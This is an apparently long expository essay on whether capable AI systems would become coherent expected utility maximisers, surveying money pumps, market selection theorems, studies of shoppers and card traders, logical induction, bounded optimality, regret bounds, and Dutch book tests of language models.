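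No such force would act on some agents. An agent that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, though its owner might have a reason to change it. If she has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have paid $2 more than they needed to. The force also doesn't obviously apply to a system that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

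How strong is the force? AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent must roughly meet before the incentive changes it:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across all its preferences.
- Its realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

People who make Allais's choices presumably fail the second condition, since nobody takes money from them for it. Grace points out that humans still make these choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer, so we can't infer from the human case how fast machines would change. The force towards coherence may often be too weak to matter. We can infer the direction of change from her argument,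 but not when an AI system would become coherent.

### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

The third of these conditions assumes more than it seems to. Suppose an agent thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also thinks it is worth exactly $2, depending on how the offer comes up. It will buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and be a dollar poorer. We see this as a waste, but the agent considered both trades fair, so by its own valuations it is no worse off than when it started. Grace asks why it should act on its dislike of losing money instead of its approval of the trades that lost it. By chaining enough trades together, it could justify nearly any price for nearly anything, and could justify becoming less coherent as easily as more. It seems to her that people do become more coherent over time, but she asks why an alien mind would too.

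Part of an answer is that an agent can use a stable preference to criticise its inconsistent ones. In the taxi example, the passenger consistently prefers having more money, so they can count the $150 as a loss whatever they think of San Jose. Most realistic agents probably have some stable preference of this kind. An agent with none might have no reason to make its preferences coherent.

Bales raises a related difficulty about an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, for example, it will spend resources to get A instead of C, which makes things worse by its maker's preferences. So the maker has a reason not to build that kind of coherent successor.

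Neither difficulty affects a training process with a consistent score, because such a process removes behaviour that scores badly whatever the agent thinks of it. The agent's own reasons matter most for self-modification, which was the focus of Omohundro's argument. In any case, Bales finds it unclear whether AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

### The price of consistency

Bales expects developers' work, selection between rival systems and help from AI to make future systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. But he doubts that they will become immune to exploitation, because he thinks the downsides of full immunity would outweigh its benefits.

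Bales starts with institutions that are exploitable even though they face fierce competition. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). The board's preferences are circular even though each member's are transitive. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as one government replaces another. Bales infers that either the cycles do little damage or voting has advantages that make up for it.

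He describes this argument as handwaving, and the comparison with a machine is loose. Alice, Bob and Carol would each lose influence if the board adopted someone else's ranking, so each has a reason to keep voting that a single AI system might not have. Still, the example shows that strong competition can leave a well-known inconsistency in place for a long time.

The benefits of immunity to exploitation are also smaller than they seem. An exploiter must know the AI's preferences and have both the motive and the means to take advantage of them. If those preferences form a circle that includes a rare mineral, the exploiter needs some of the mineral. Anyone who can do all this could probably lie to the AI, threaten it, or use better information to beat it on the stock market, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of these. Events can also lead an agent round a circle without an exploiter,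 but that is a reason to fix only the circles likely to come up. Bales leaves open whether AI systems would be easier to exploit than people, for instance because an adversary might obtain their source code.

Effort that goes into satisfying the axioms could instead go into improving the system in other ways, such as making it better at finance. Satisfying them also takes a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts must consider $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. It can reduce this number by using fewer facts, but then it may miss something important.

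Bales accepts that weaker versions of the premise might be true. AI systems might approximate an unexploitable agent as closely as their computing power allows. They might behave like maximisers only in situations they are likely to meet, such as those that resemble their training, or only where people could otherwise exploit them. The last version is very close to Yudkowsky's claim that people won't be able to predict a costly violation, so Bales and Yudkowsky disagree less than it first appears. On either view, we should expect the most coherence where losses are frequent and easy to see.

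### Who survives in a market?

In the 1950s, Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman argued that firms need not calculate how to maximise profits, because the market would eliminate those that didn't behave as if they had. But Alchian recognised that selection can favour only behaviour that somebody already exhibits, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys later work on the idea that markets select for profit maximisation.

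Another limit is that an agent can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still go broke. Suppose gamblers can repeatedly stake any share of their wealth, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One gambler maximises her expected money, which is consistent with the axioms. She stakes everything each round because this raises her expected wealth by 20%, but her chance of not being broke after ten rounds is about 0.6%. Another gambler always stakes a tenth of his wealth out of habit, and in the long run his wealth grows by about 1.5% a round. The best possible long-run growth rate, about 2%, comes from staking a fifth, which is what an expected utility maximiser would do if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth.

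In an asset market, the traders' own decisions set the odds, but selection works in much the same way. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if a single trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth in share of wealth, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and a savings rate as high as anyone's has such a rule. Coherence helps only when it leads to growth, so traders who use other rational rules, which produce slower growth, can lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality.

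Later theorems are more favourable to the 1950s argument, but they only compare expected utility maximisers with one another. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) studied traders who all maximise expected utility but differ in their beliefs. They assumed complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible state of the world. If the traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. Intuitively, each trader sells her claims on sequences of events she considers impossible and buys claims on the ones she expects, so in the end only those who expected what actually happens have anything left.

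In the simplest case, where the state in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution, each trader has a survival index

$$\kappa_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{p^i_s}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, $p_s$ is the true probability of state $s$, and $p^i_s$ is the probability the trader gives it. A trader with a lower index than another trader vanishes, meaning that her consumption tends to zero. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and a trader believes it is 55%. Her mistake lowers her index by about 0.005, so she vanishes if a trader with correct beliefs is equally patient. But if her discount factor is 0.96 and his is 0.95, her greater patience raises her index by about 0.010 relative to his. This outweighs her mistake, so he vanishes despite his correct beliefs.

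These theorems can't show that markets remove incoherence, because they cover only coherent traders. They also describe only the long run. If both traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, the wealth of the trader who believes 55% halves relative to the other's about every 136 periods. Over a few dozen periods, luck could easily hide the difference.

These results are also fragile. When markets are incomplete, over-optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that rational traders spend more now and save less, and the rational traders disappear instead. Even for complete markets, *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, which had stated a sufficient condition for a trader to disappear.

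Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a similar problem for firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends discounted. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that such a firm keeps only limited reserves, so with probability 1 it eventually has a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that were not maximising.

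### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection is also an optimisation process with its own score, and it too can leave poor strategies in place. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) uses replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies become more common when they do better than average, to study strategies that are never the best reply to anything the other players might do. The walker's raincoat, which only a coin toss could beat, was one such strategy. A strategy like this can survive if individuals can inherit only a fixed action, but not if they can also inherit the coin toss.

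The paper then adds individuals who inherit an optimising rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population. These optimisers don't necessarily drive out players who inherit a dominated strategy, presumably in part because they are always responding to a population that has since changed.

Selection can also favour behaviour that only looks inconsistent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal which gains food as fast as possible can violate transitivity, and can change its choice between two options when a third is added. This happens because the food in front of the animal is also evidence about what it will find next. For example, a bird that would normally eat a berry might leave it if a beetle has just slipped under a leaf nearby, because the beetle could come out again while the bird was eating.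 The bird's choices would fit a utility function if we described its options in enough detail, which is the problem of fine individuation again.

There is some evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate. Bales suggests that a more intelligent agent can represent more of the world and have more detailed preferences about it, which creates more ways for those preferences to conflict. If so, making an agent more capable could at first make it less coherent. The comparison between species is only suggestive, since animals may be more coherent simply because they have fewer preferences to reconcile.

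### Shoppers and card collectors

One study directly estimated how much money people could lose by choosing inconsistently. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) used two years of checkout scanner data, starting in June 1991, on food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city. Echenique, Lee and Shum looked for cycles in these purchases. In the simplest cycle, a household buys one basket when it could have afforded a second, and later buys the second when the first would have been cheaper. No fixed utility function fits both choices, assuming that the household prefers more food to less.

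The money pump index is the share of the household's spending that a trader could extract by buying each basket when it is cheap and reselling it when it is expensive. For a cycle of $n$ baskets $x^1, \dots, x^n$ bought at prices $p^1, \dots, p^n$, it is

$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot (x^k - x^{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot x^k},$$

where $x^{n+1}$ is the first basket again. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example in which a shopper pays $11 for one basket when a second would have cost $8, and later pays $9 for the second when the first would have cost $7. The trader could make $3 on one exchange and $2 on the other, which is $5 out of $20, or 25%.

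Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one cycle. Most cycles were much milder than Kader's example. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. Poorer, older, smaller and less educated households had more severe violations.

Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were perfectly consistent and that errors in the recorded prices had produced the cycles. However, their test rejects too rarely by design, so this is weak evidence of consistency. They also had to leave out long cycles, because 26 observations per household allow about $4 \times 10^{25}$ cycles. Kader found a way to sample cycles of every length and obtained nearly the same average, 6.07% compared with 6.10%.

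A trader could have taken the 6%, but no such trader existed, so the households did not lose $12.80 a month to anyone. They therefore had little reason to notice their cycles, let alone remove them. The study also covers only choices between baskets of food, and a household that passed the test perfectly could still make both of Allais's choices.

The economist John List studied people who do lose out by being inconsistent. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he gave 74 professional dealers and 74 ordinary visitors at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia each, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. Of the dealers, 45% did, but only 23% of the visitors did, which suggests that many visitors would have kept whichever item they were given.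 Frequent traders among the visitors swapped about as often as the dealers, at 47%, compared with 7% of visitors who traded less.

List found that trading experience itself significantly reduced this attachment to possessions, so the pattern isn't only due to less attached people being more likely to take up trading. In a 2004 study of more than 375 people, he used mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers don't trade, and the experienced traders again showed little attachment to what they had been given. What they learned in one market therefore carried over to goods they had never traded there. Frequent traders have many chances to notice a bargain they have missed, whereas the shoppers had no way of finding out about their cycles.

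## What do results about the limit say about an agent with finite time and computing power?

Full coherence takes more time and memory than any real agent has. Card dealers, for example, lose much of their attachment to possessions by trading, but no amount of trading would make them consistent about everything. Several theorems still show that a limited agent can become coherent, or nearly as good as its hardware allows, if it runs for long enough. Most of these theorems don't specify how long that is, so they don't help us forecast what an AI system will do at a particular date.

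### Why exact coherence is out of reach

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule considers every state the world might be in. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the new evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent describes the world with 100 yes-or-no facts, it has $2^{100}$ states to consider, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that handled $10^{18}$ states a second would need about 40,000 years for one update.

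A Bayesian network, which records only the direct dependencies between facts, often greatly shortens the calculation. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating in such networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network. Choosing well can be just as difficult. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many decisions people face are computationally intractable to solve optimally, so people use rules of thumb.

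Probability theory also assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from ordinary mathematics, so the rules of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be just as certain about the digit. A person who hasn't worked it out and puts the chance at 10% is incoherent. A bookmaker who has worked it out can pay her 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7, and is sure to gain 90 cents.

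A bookmaker can sometimes guarantee a profit without knowing whether a theorem is true. Take Arbital's case of a theorem and a helpful lemma, and suppose the agent gives the theorem a probability of 30% but, after thinking of the lemma, gives the two together 60%. The bookmaker could buy a $1 bet on the theorem from the agent for 30 cents, then mention the lemma and sell the agent a $1 bet on both for 60 cents. If the second bet pays out, so does the first, so the bookmaker gains at least 30 cents whether or not the theorem is true. To rule out such losses, the agent would have to think of every helpful lemma before quoting a price for any theorem.

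Even checking a fixed list of beliefs for contradictions can be hard. Suppose 101 people sit round a table, and an agent is certain, for each pair of neighbours, that one supports the red team and the other the blue. Any 100 of these beliefs could be true together, but not all 101, because two colours can't alternate round a ring with an odd number of seats. A trader who examines only 100 of the beliefs won't find the contradiction, but one who examines them all can sell the agent 101 bets for $1 each, with each bet paying $1 if a particular pair supports different teams. The trader collects $101 and pays out at most $100.

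Most large sets of beliefs lack the ring's obvious pattern. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) draws on earlier proofs that the general problem is NP-complete. As with updating, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Limits and dates

Let $L_n$ be the amount an agent could lose to an exploiter at step $n$. An asymptotic result might establish that

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} L_n = 0,$$

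which means that for any positive number $\varepsilon$, however small, there is some step $N$ after which the loss stays below $\varepsilon$. The result guarantees that $N$ exists without giving its value. A finite-time result would instead establish that

$$L_n \leq b(n) \quad \text{for every } n,$$

where $b$ is a function we can calculate.

Suppose agent A's exploitable loss is $1/\sqrt{n}$ at step $n$, while agent B's is 1 until step one trillion and 0 afterwards. Both losses converge to zero, so a theorem about convergence alone does not distinguish the two agents. But at step 10,000, A can lose 0.01 and B can lose 1. Over the first 10,000 steps, A's losses add up to about 199 and B's to 10,000. If each step takes one second, B will need almost 32,000 years to reach zero loss, though A never reaches it exactly.

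Knowing the rate of convergence helps only if we also know the constants. If we know only that an agent's loss at step $n$ is at most $C/\sqrt{n}$ for some fixed $C$, then $C$ could be a million. The bound at step 10,000 would then be 10,000, which is no use if the agent can't lose more than 1 per step.

Levine describes an unsolved problem of this sort. It concerns two copies of a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove, within a fixed number of symbols, that the other will cooperate too. The theorem shows that the two copies cooperate once the permitted proofs are long enough, but not how long that is. Levine asks for an explicit bound, which would give a proof length that is sufficient.

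### Logical induction

The best-developed theory of coherence for limited reasoners is logical induction. Its inventors wanted to describe a reasoner who can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Every day, the reasoner publishes a price for a share in each statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements.

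The traders are computer programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Each must work out its strategy for day $n$ in an amount of time that grows no faster than some power of $n$. To judge how a trader is doing, we look at every way of assigning true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the theorem-prover has established so far. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ and $W$ is one of these assignments, then

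$$W\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big)$$

is what the trader's holdings would be worth on day $n$ under that assignment. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all assignments, never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise the condition as a ban on unbounded profit from finite risk.

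This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, since it considers only traders who could find their bets in a reasonable time, but it still has strong consequences. Suppose the price of a provable statement settled at 90 cents. A trader could wait for the proof, then buy a share every day and gain 10 cents each time, forever. So the price must converge to $1. By similar arguments, all prices converge, and their limits obey the rules of probability.

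A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The inductor learns to be confident by day $n$ that the output on input $n$ is one of those three numbers, even if computing it would take a thousand years. It also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even if it can't tell which is correct. This gives Garrabrant and colleagues an answer to the objection that coherence in the limit is trivial because a reasoner could achieve much of it by giving every statement a probability of zero until it is proved.

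### What a logical inductor may do on day 23

These guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on the 23rd day. The definition also allows every price to be zero on each of the first trillion days.

They also describe an inductor that has not yet learned how the word "and" works. On day 17 it gives one statement a probability of 1%, but gives a probability of 12% to that statement and another both being true. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the second figure by the first, which gives 1,200%. This is a crude form of the mistake about the theorem and the lemma, and the inductor will eventually correct it.

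Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm shows why corrections can take so long. It lists all the efficient traders, combines them into one trading firm, and searches each day for prices at which the firm would gain almost nothing. But it admits the $k$th trader only on day $k$. If only the millionth trader can exploit some contradiction, no trader will correct the prices before day one million.

The proof does imply a limit on profits that holds every day. The algorithm keeps the firm's total gain below $1, and each trader has a fixed weight within the firm, so the $k$th trader, with a budget of $b$ dollars, can never be more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars ahead. For the tenth trader with a $1 budget, the limit is $6,144. For the hundredth, it is about $8 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. This is technically a finite-time result, but it is useless for all but the first few traders.

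Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no better algorithm could come with a useful general rate of convergence. Suppose we could calculate, for any statement and any target below $1, a deadline after which the price must stay above the target if the statement is provable. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever at or below a target after its deadline. We would eventually find a proof if the statement is provable, and otherwise such a price, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no computer program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. This argument rules out deadlines that work for all statements, though not deadlines for some restricted class of them.

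Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time abysmal and don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which has inspired practical methods. They suggest trying a version with a small set of very fast traders.

Logical induction also concerns only beliefs, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a similar theory of choice. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. Hypotheses also specify options and predict rewards. The agent counts as rational if it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those whose predicted rewards materialise. Such an agent learns, for example, to value bets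 on remote digits of π at their average payoff. But an agent that ignored every hypothesis for its first trillion decisions could still meet the definition.

### The best program for the machine

Logical induction weakens the coherence requirement enough for a computer to meet it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) instead proposes a standard called bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Russell and Subramanian were criticising AI researchers for designing systems that would find the right action eventually, such as a chess program that picks the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long.

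Bounded optimality is not a result about the limit. If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one must be the best. But it is usually very hard to find or to recognise, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n).$$

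Here $M$ is the machine, $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is how well a program does in the worst environment of complexity $n$. The variable $n$ measures the environment's complexity, not how long the agent has been running. A program can meet the standard while doing badly in every environment less complex than $n_0$, and it may need a machine a billion times faster to keep up in the others.

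The standard is much more informative when $k$ is known. In one example, a system can use three rules, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. It must answer by a deadline that could fall at any point in the next ten seconds. The best plan is to run the two-second rule and then the five-second rule, which gives an answer of quality 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven.

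Russell and Subramanian's general-purpose program can be used without knowing how likely each deadline is. It runs the best plan for a deadline of one second, then for two, four and eight seconds. In this example, that means running the two-second rule twice and then the seven-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At any deadline, its answer is therefore at least as good as that of the best plan on the original machine.

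They also prove a finite-time result about a system that learns its rules from examples. If each learned rule is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule of its length, and the system's estimate of each rule's quality is probably within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the system's program falls short of the best possible one by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. If the best program uses three rules, and each of these errors has a 1% chance of being larger, the bound holds with probability at least 94%. The number of examples required grows only moderately as the permitted errors shrink.

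The best program for a small machine may still be incoherent, because the time needed to remove some inconsistencies would be worth more than the losses they cause. Limited agents can also behave very differently from unlimited ones. Russell and Subramanian mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. If two unlimited players know exactly how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that players with sufficiently limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. So we can't assume that an agent given more computing power will behave as it does now, only with fewer mistakes.

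### An ideal agent that sits still

Unlimited computing power would not guarantee sensible behaviour. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. It updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is an expected utility maximiser from the first step.

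Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on how we measure simplicity. That measure depends on the programming language we use to describe environments, and an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Suppose the policy is to sit still. For every environment, we can describe another that is identical as long as the agent sits still, but gives it no further reward once it moves. If the prior gives these punishing environments 99.9% of the probability, moving can earn at most 0.1% of the maximum reward in expectation. The agent therefore keeps sitting still for as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. It never sees any evidence against the punishing environments, because they look exactly like the others until it moves.

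Leike and Hutter chose this prior because it causes trouble, and a real agent's starting beliefs might be much better. But their agent breaks no rule of probability or expected utility, so coherence alone can't exclude its behaviour. They also prove that every policy is undominated if we count all computable environments, so avoiding dominated strategies rules out no policy in this setting. This is because, for any two policies that behave differently, some environment gives more reward to the first and another gives more to the second.

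### Regret bounds

The theory of online learning provides a useful finite-time guarantee. A learner has $N$ strategies to choose from. In each of $T$ rounds it follows one of them, then finds out how much each would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the single strategy that had the lowest total loss over the $T$ rounds.

One simple method is to choose strategies at random, giving each a weight that shrinks as its losses grow. If strategy $i$ has lost $L_i$ so far, its weight is $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give the standard analysis in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006):

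1. The weights add up to $N$ at the start, and by the end their total is at least the weight of the best strategy, $e^{-\eta L_{\min}}$.
2. In a round where the learner's expected loss is $\ell$, the total weight shrinks to at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$ times what it was.
3. Comparing the start with the end, the expected regret is at most $\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$.
4. The best choice of $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which makes the bound

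$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For 10 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 2.303 / 2}$, or about 107 in total and 0.011 per round. It holds even if an opponent who knows the method fixes all the losses in advance. The learner needs to update only ten weights per round.

With a million strategies, the bound rises only to about 263, or 0.026 per round, but the learner must keep track of a million weights. With $2^{100}$ strategies, the bound would be only about 589, but no computer could run the method directly. Having many strategies therefore requires few extra rounds, but it can require an enormous amount of computation.

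Regret still doesn't measure incoherence. Suppose all ten strategies send the learner round the three cities by taxi, at the same fare. Its regret is zero because no strategy does better, yet it pays $150 for every lap. Conversely, a perfectly coherent agent might follow a bad strategy because it is certain the strategy is good. If that strategy loses 1 in every round and another loses nothing, the agent's regret after 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

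The comparison can also leave out the effects of earlier choices. It measures what another strategy would have lost in the rounds the learner actually faced, but a strategy of staying at home might have led to different rounds, in which the passenger still had her money. The bound covers the total over all 10,000 rounds, so it doesn't show how badly the learner could do in round 500.

### Bounded Dutch books

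We can measure incoherence if we limit how many beliefs an exploiter may combine. Dragonevskiy considers traders who can bet on at most $k$ logically related statements at a time, and measures the largest profit they can guarantee per share traded. For example, if a person gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, a trader can sell her one share in each outcome for a total of \$1.30. Exactly one share will pay out \$1, so the trader makes 30 cents on two shares, or 15 cents per share.

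The profit also equals the distance from her probabilities to the nearest coherent pair, measured by the larger of the two changes. She could become coherent by lowering each probability by 0.15, to 45% and 55%, and no coherent pair is closer.

For any fixed $k$, the time needed to look for such bets grows only as a power of the number of statements. 1,000 statements form about 167 million groups of three or fewer, which a computer can check. Raising $k$ catches more contradictions but takes longer. A trader limited to three statements can exploit the coin bettor, but will never find the contradiction about the 101 people round the table.

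Dragonevskiy also shows that correcting incoherence improves accuracy, whatever the truth turns out to be. One way to score the coin bettor is to add the squared errors of her two probabilities, so that a lower score is better. With probabilities of 60% for heads and 70% for tails, her score is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if the coin lands heads and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it lands tails. At 45% and 55%, the scores are 0.605 and 0.405, so the correction lowers her score by 0.045 either way. This gives a learner a reason to repair its beliefs even if nobody offers it a bet, provided the repair is worth the time and computing power needed to find it.

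Dragonevskiy applied this measure to language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The largest profits came from asking the same question in different formats, or asking about a statement and its negation. Training a model against an exploiter cut the profits on negation by a factor of about a hundred, but in half the runs the model collapsed into uninformative answers. A model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of 50% is safe from such bets, but its answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true.

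More training doesn't always move a system towards coherence. Dragonevskiy imagines a model trained on equal amounts of text from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Each has a usual writing style but sometimes writes like the other. If a style identifies its author 60% of the time, a model that predicts the text as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 60% when asked in the asserting author's style and 40% when asked in the denying author's. A trader can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it back for 60, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

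The two answers are sensible predictions of what comes next, because style was good evidence about the author in the training text. But a user's choice of style is no evidence of whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy concludes that the fault lies in the training objective, and that no amount of data or scale will remove it unless the objective includes a term that compares answers across styles. In this case, the model would still be incoherent at the limit of training. The proof covers only training to predict text, and developers also train models in other ways afterwards.

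### Which results could support a claim about a given date?

| Result | What has to grow without limit | What it permits before then |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Days of trading | Any prices at all, for any finite number of days |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Decisions faced | Ignoring good hypotheses for any finite number of decisions |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Complexity of the environment | Any behaviour in environments simpler than $n_0$ |
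| Learning bound for bounded optimality | Nothing | A probable shortfall of at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$ |
| Regret bound | Nothing | An expected excess loss of up to 0.011 per round, in the example above |
| Bounded Dutch book test | Nothing | Contradictions that involve more than $k$ statements |

The first two results can't support a claim about any particular date. They show that a limited reasoner can achieve coherent beliefs and sensible choices in the limit, but an agent could satisfy either definition and still be badly exploitable for as long as it is in use. Asymptotic bounded optimality could support a claim about a date if someone also worked out $k$ and $n_0$ for the particular machine and environment.

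The other three can support claims about what happens by a given time, but only narrow ones. A regret bound lets us predict, before a learner starts, how far it can fall behind its best strategy by round 10,000. This prediction holds only if the learner uses the right method and sees how every strategy would have done. We can run a bounded Dutch book test on a system whose design we don't understand, but the result applies only to the version we tested and the statements we asked about.

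Neither result establishes the conclusion of the coherence argument, which is about an agent's preferences as a whole. An agent could pass the Dutch book test on every statement we check, and have very low regret, while still making both of Allais's choices or having no preference between the egg and the album. A theorem about when an agent with a given amount of computing power would become an expected utility maximiser would have to bound those departures too, and none of these results does.

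## At what stage of development would the pattern become visible?

We can't use the finite-time results to calculate when an AI system would start to look like an expected utility maximiser, so a forecast has to rest on other grounds. On one view, coherence doesn't matter much yet, even if its defenders are right about nearly everything.

If sufficiently capable agents do end up as bounded maximisers, this might happen only far beyond the human level. In that case, the first AI systems to outperform people at science or engineering would still be inconsistent in many ways, and their behaviour would depend mainly on how developers had trained them. People will build, study and try to align these systems first, and may use them to help align later ones. Knowing what much later systems converge to would be of little use in this work.

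Humans are good evidence for this position, since they have built nuclear reactors and gone to the moon and still make Allais's choices.

### The case for a late appearance

Omohundro's early version of the coherence argument already treated the rational economic agent as a limit, and AI Impacts adds that the pressure towards coherence may fail to change an agent at any particular time. Richard Ngo turned the point into an objection in September 2021, during a series of written online debates with Yudkowsky about AI risk, moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo allowed that Yudkowsky might be right about the limit of increasing intelligence, but argued that the earliest systems above human level matter most. People depart from the ideal in many ways, and the culture they grow up in affects how far. Early AI systems could therefore be superhuman and still depart far from it, in whatever directions their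 training pushed them.

His example was an AI that developers train on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would analyse the data very well, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, much as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 lost track of a long text. Remembering things over long periods is a separate skill that the training would not have rewarded. After the debate, Ngo wrote up his own views, beginning with the point that AI had already solved several "grand challenges" with systems that were far from general.

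Yudkowsky responded to Ngo's example by citing Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Neither man found a tenfold extension surprising. A tenfold extension in time would turn three days into a month, which would close the gap in Ngo's example. But the comparison is loose, because taking in a longer text may be much easier than carrying out a longer plan.

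*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, goes further than Ngo and suggests that the pattern may never appear. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if it approximately maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no animal fits this description and that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that does. Animals instead have values that influence their decisions more in some contexts than in others. Play, friendship and love probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet animals seem to value them for their own sake.

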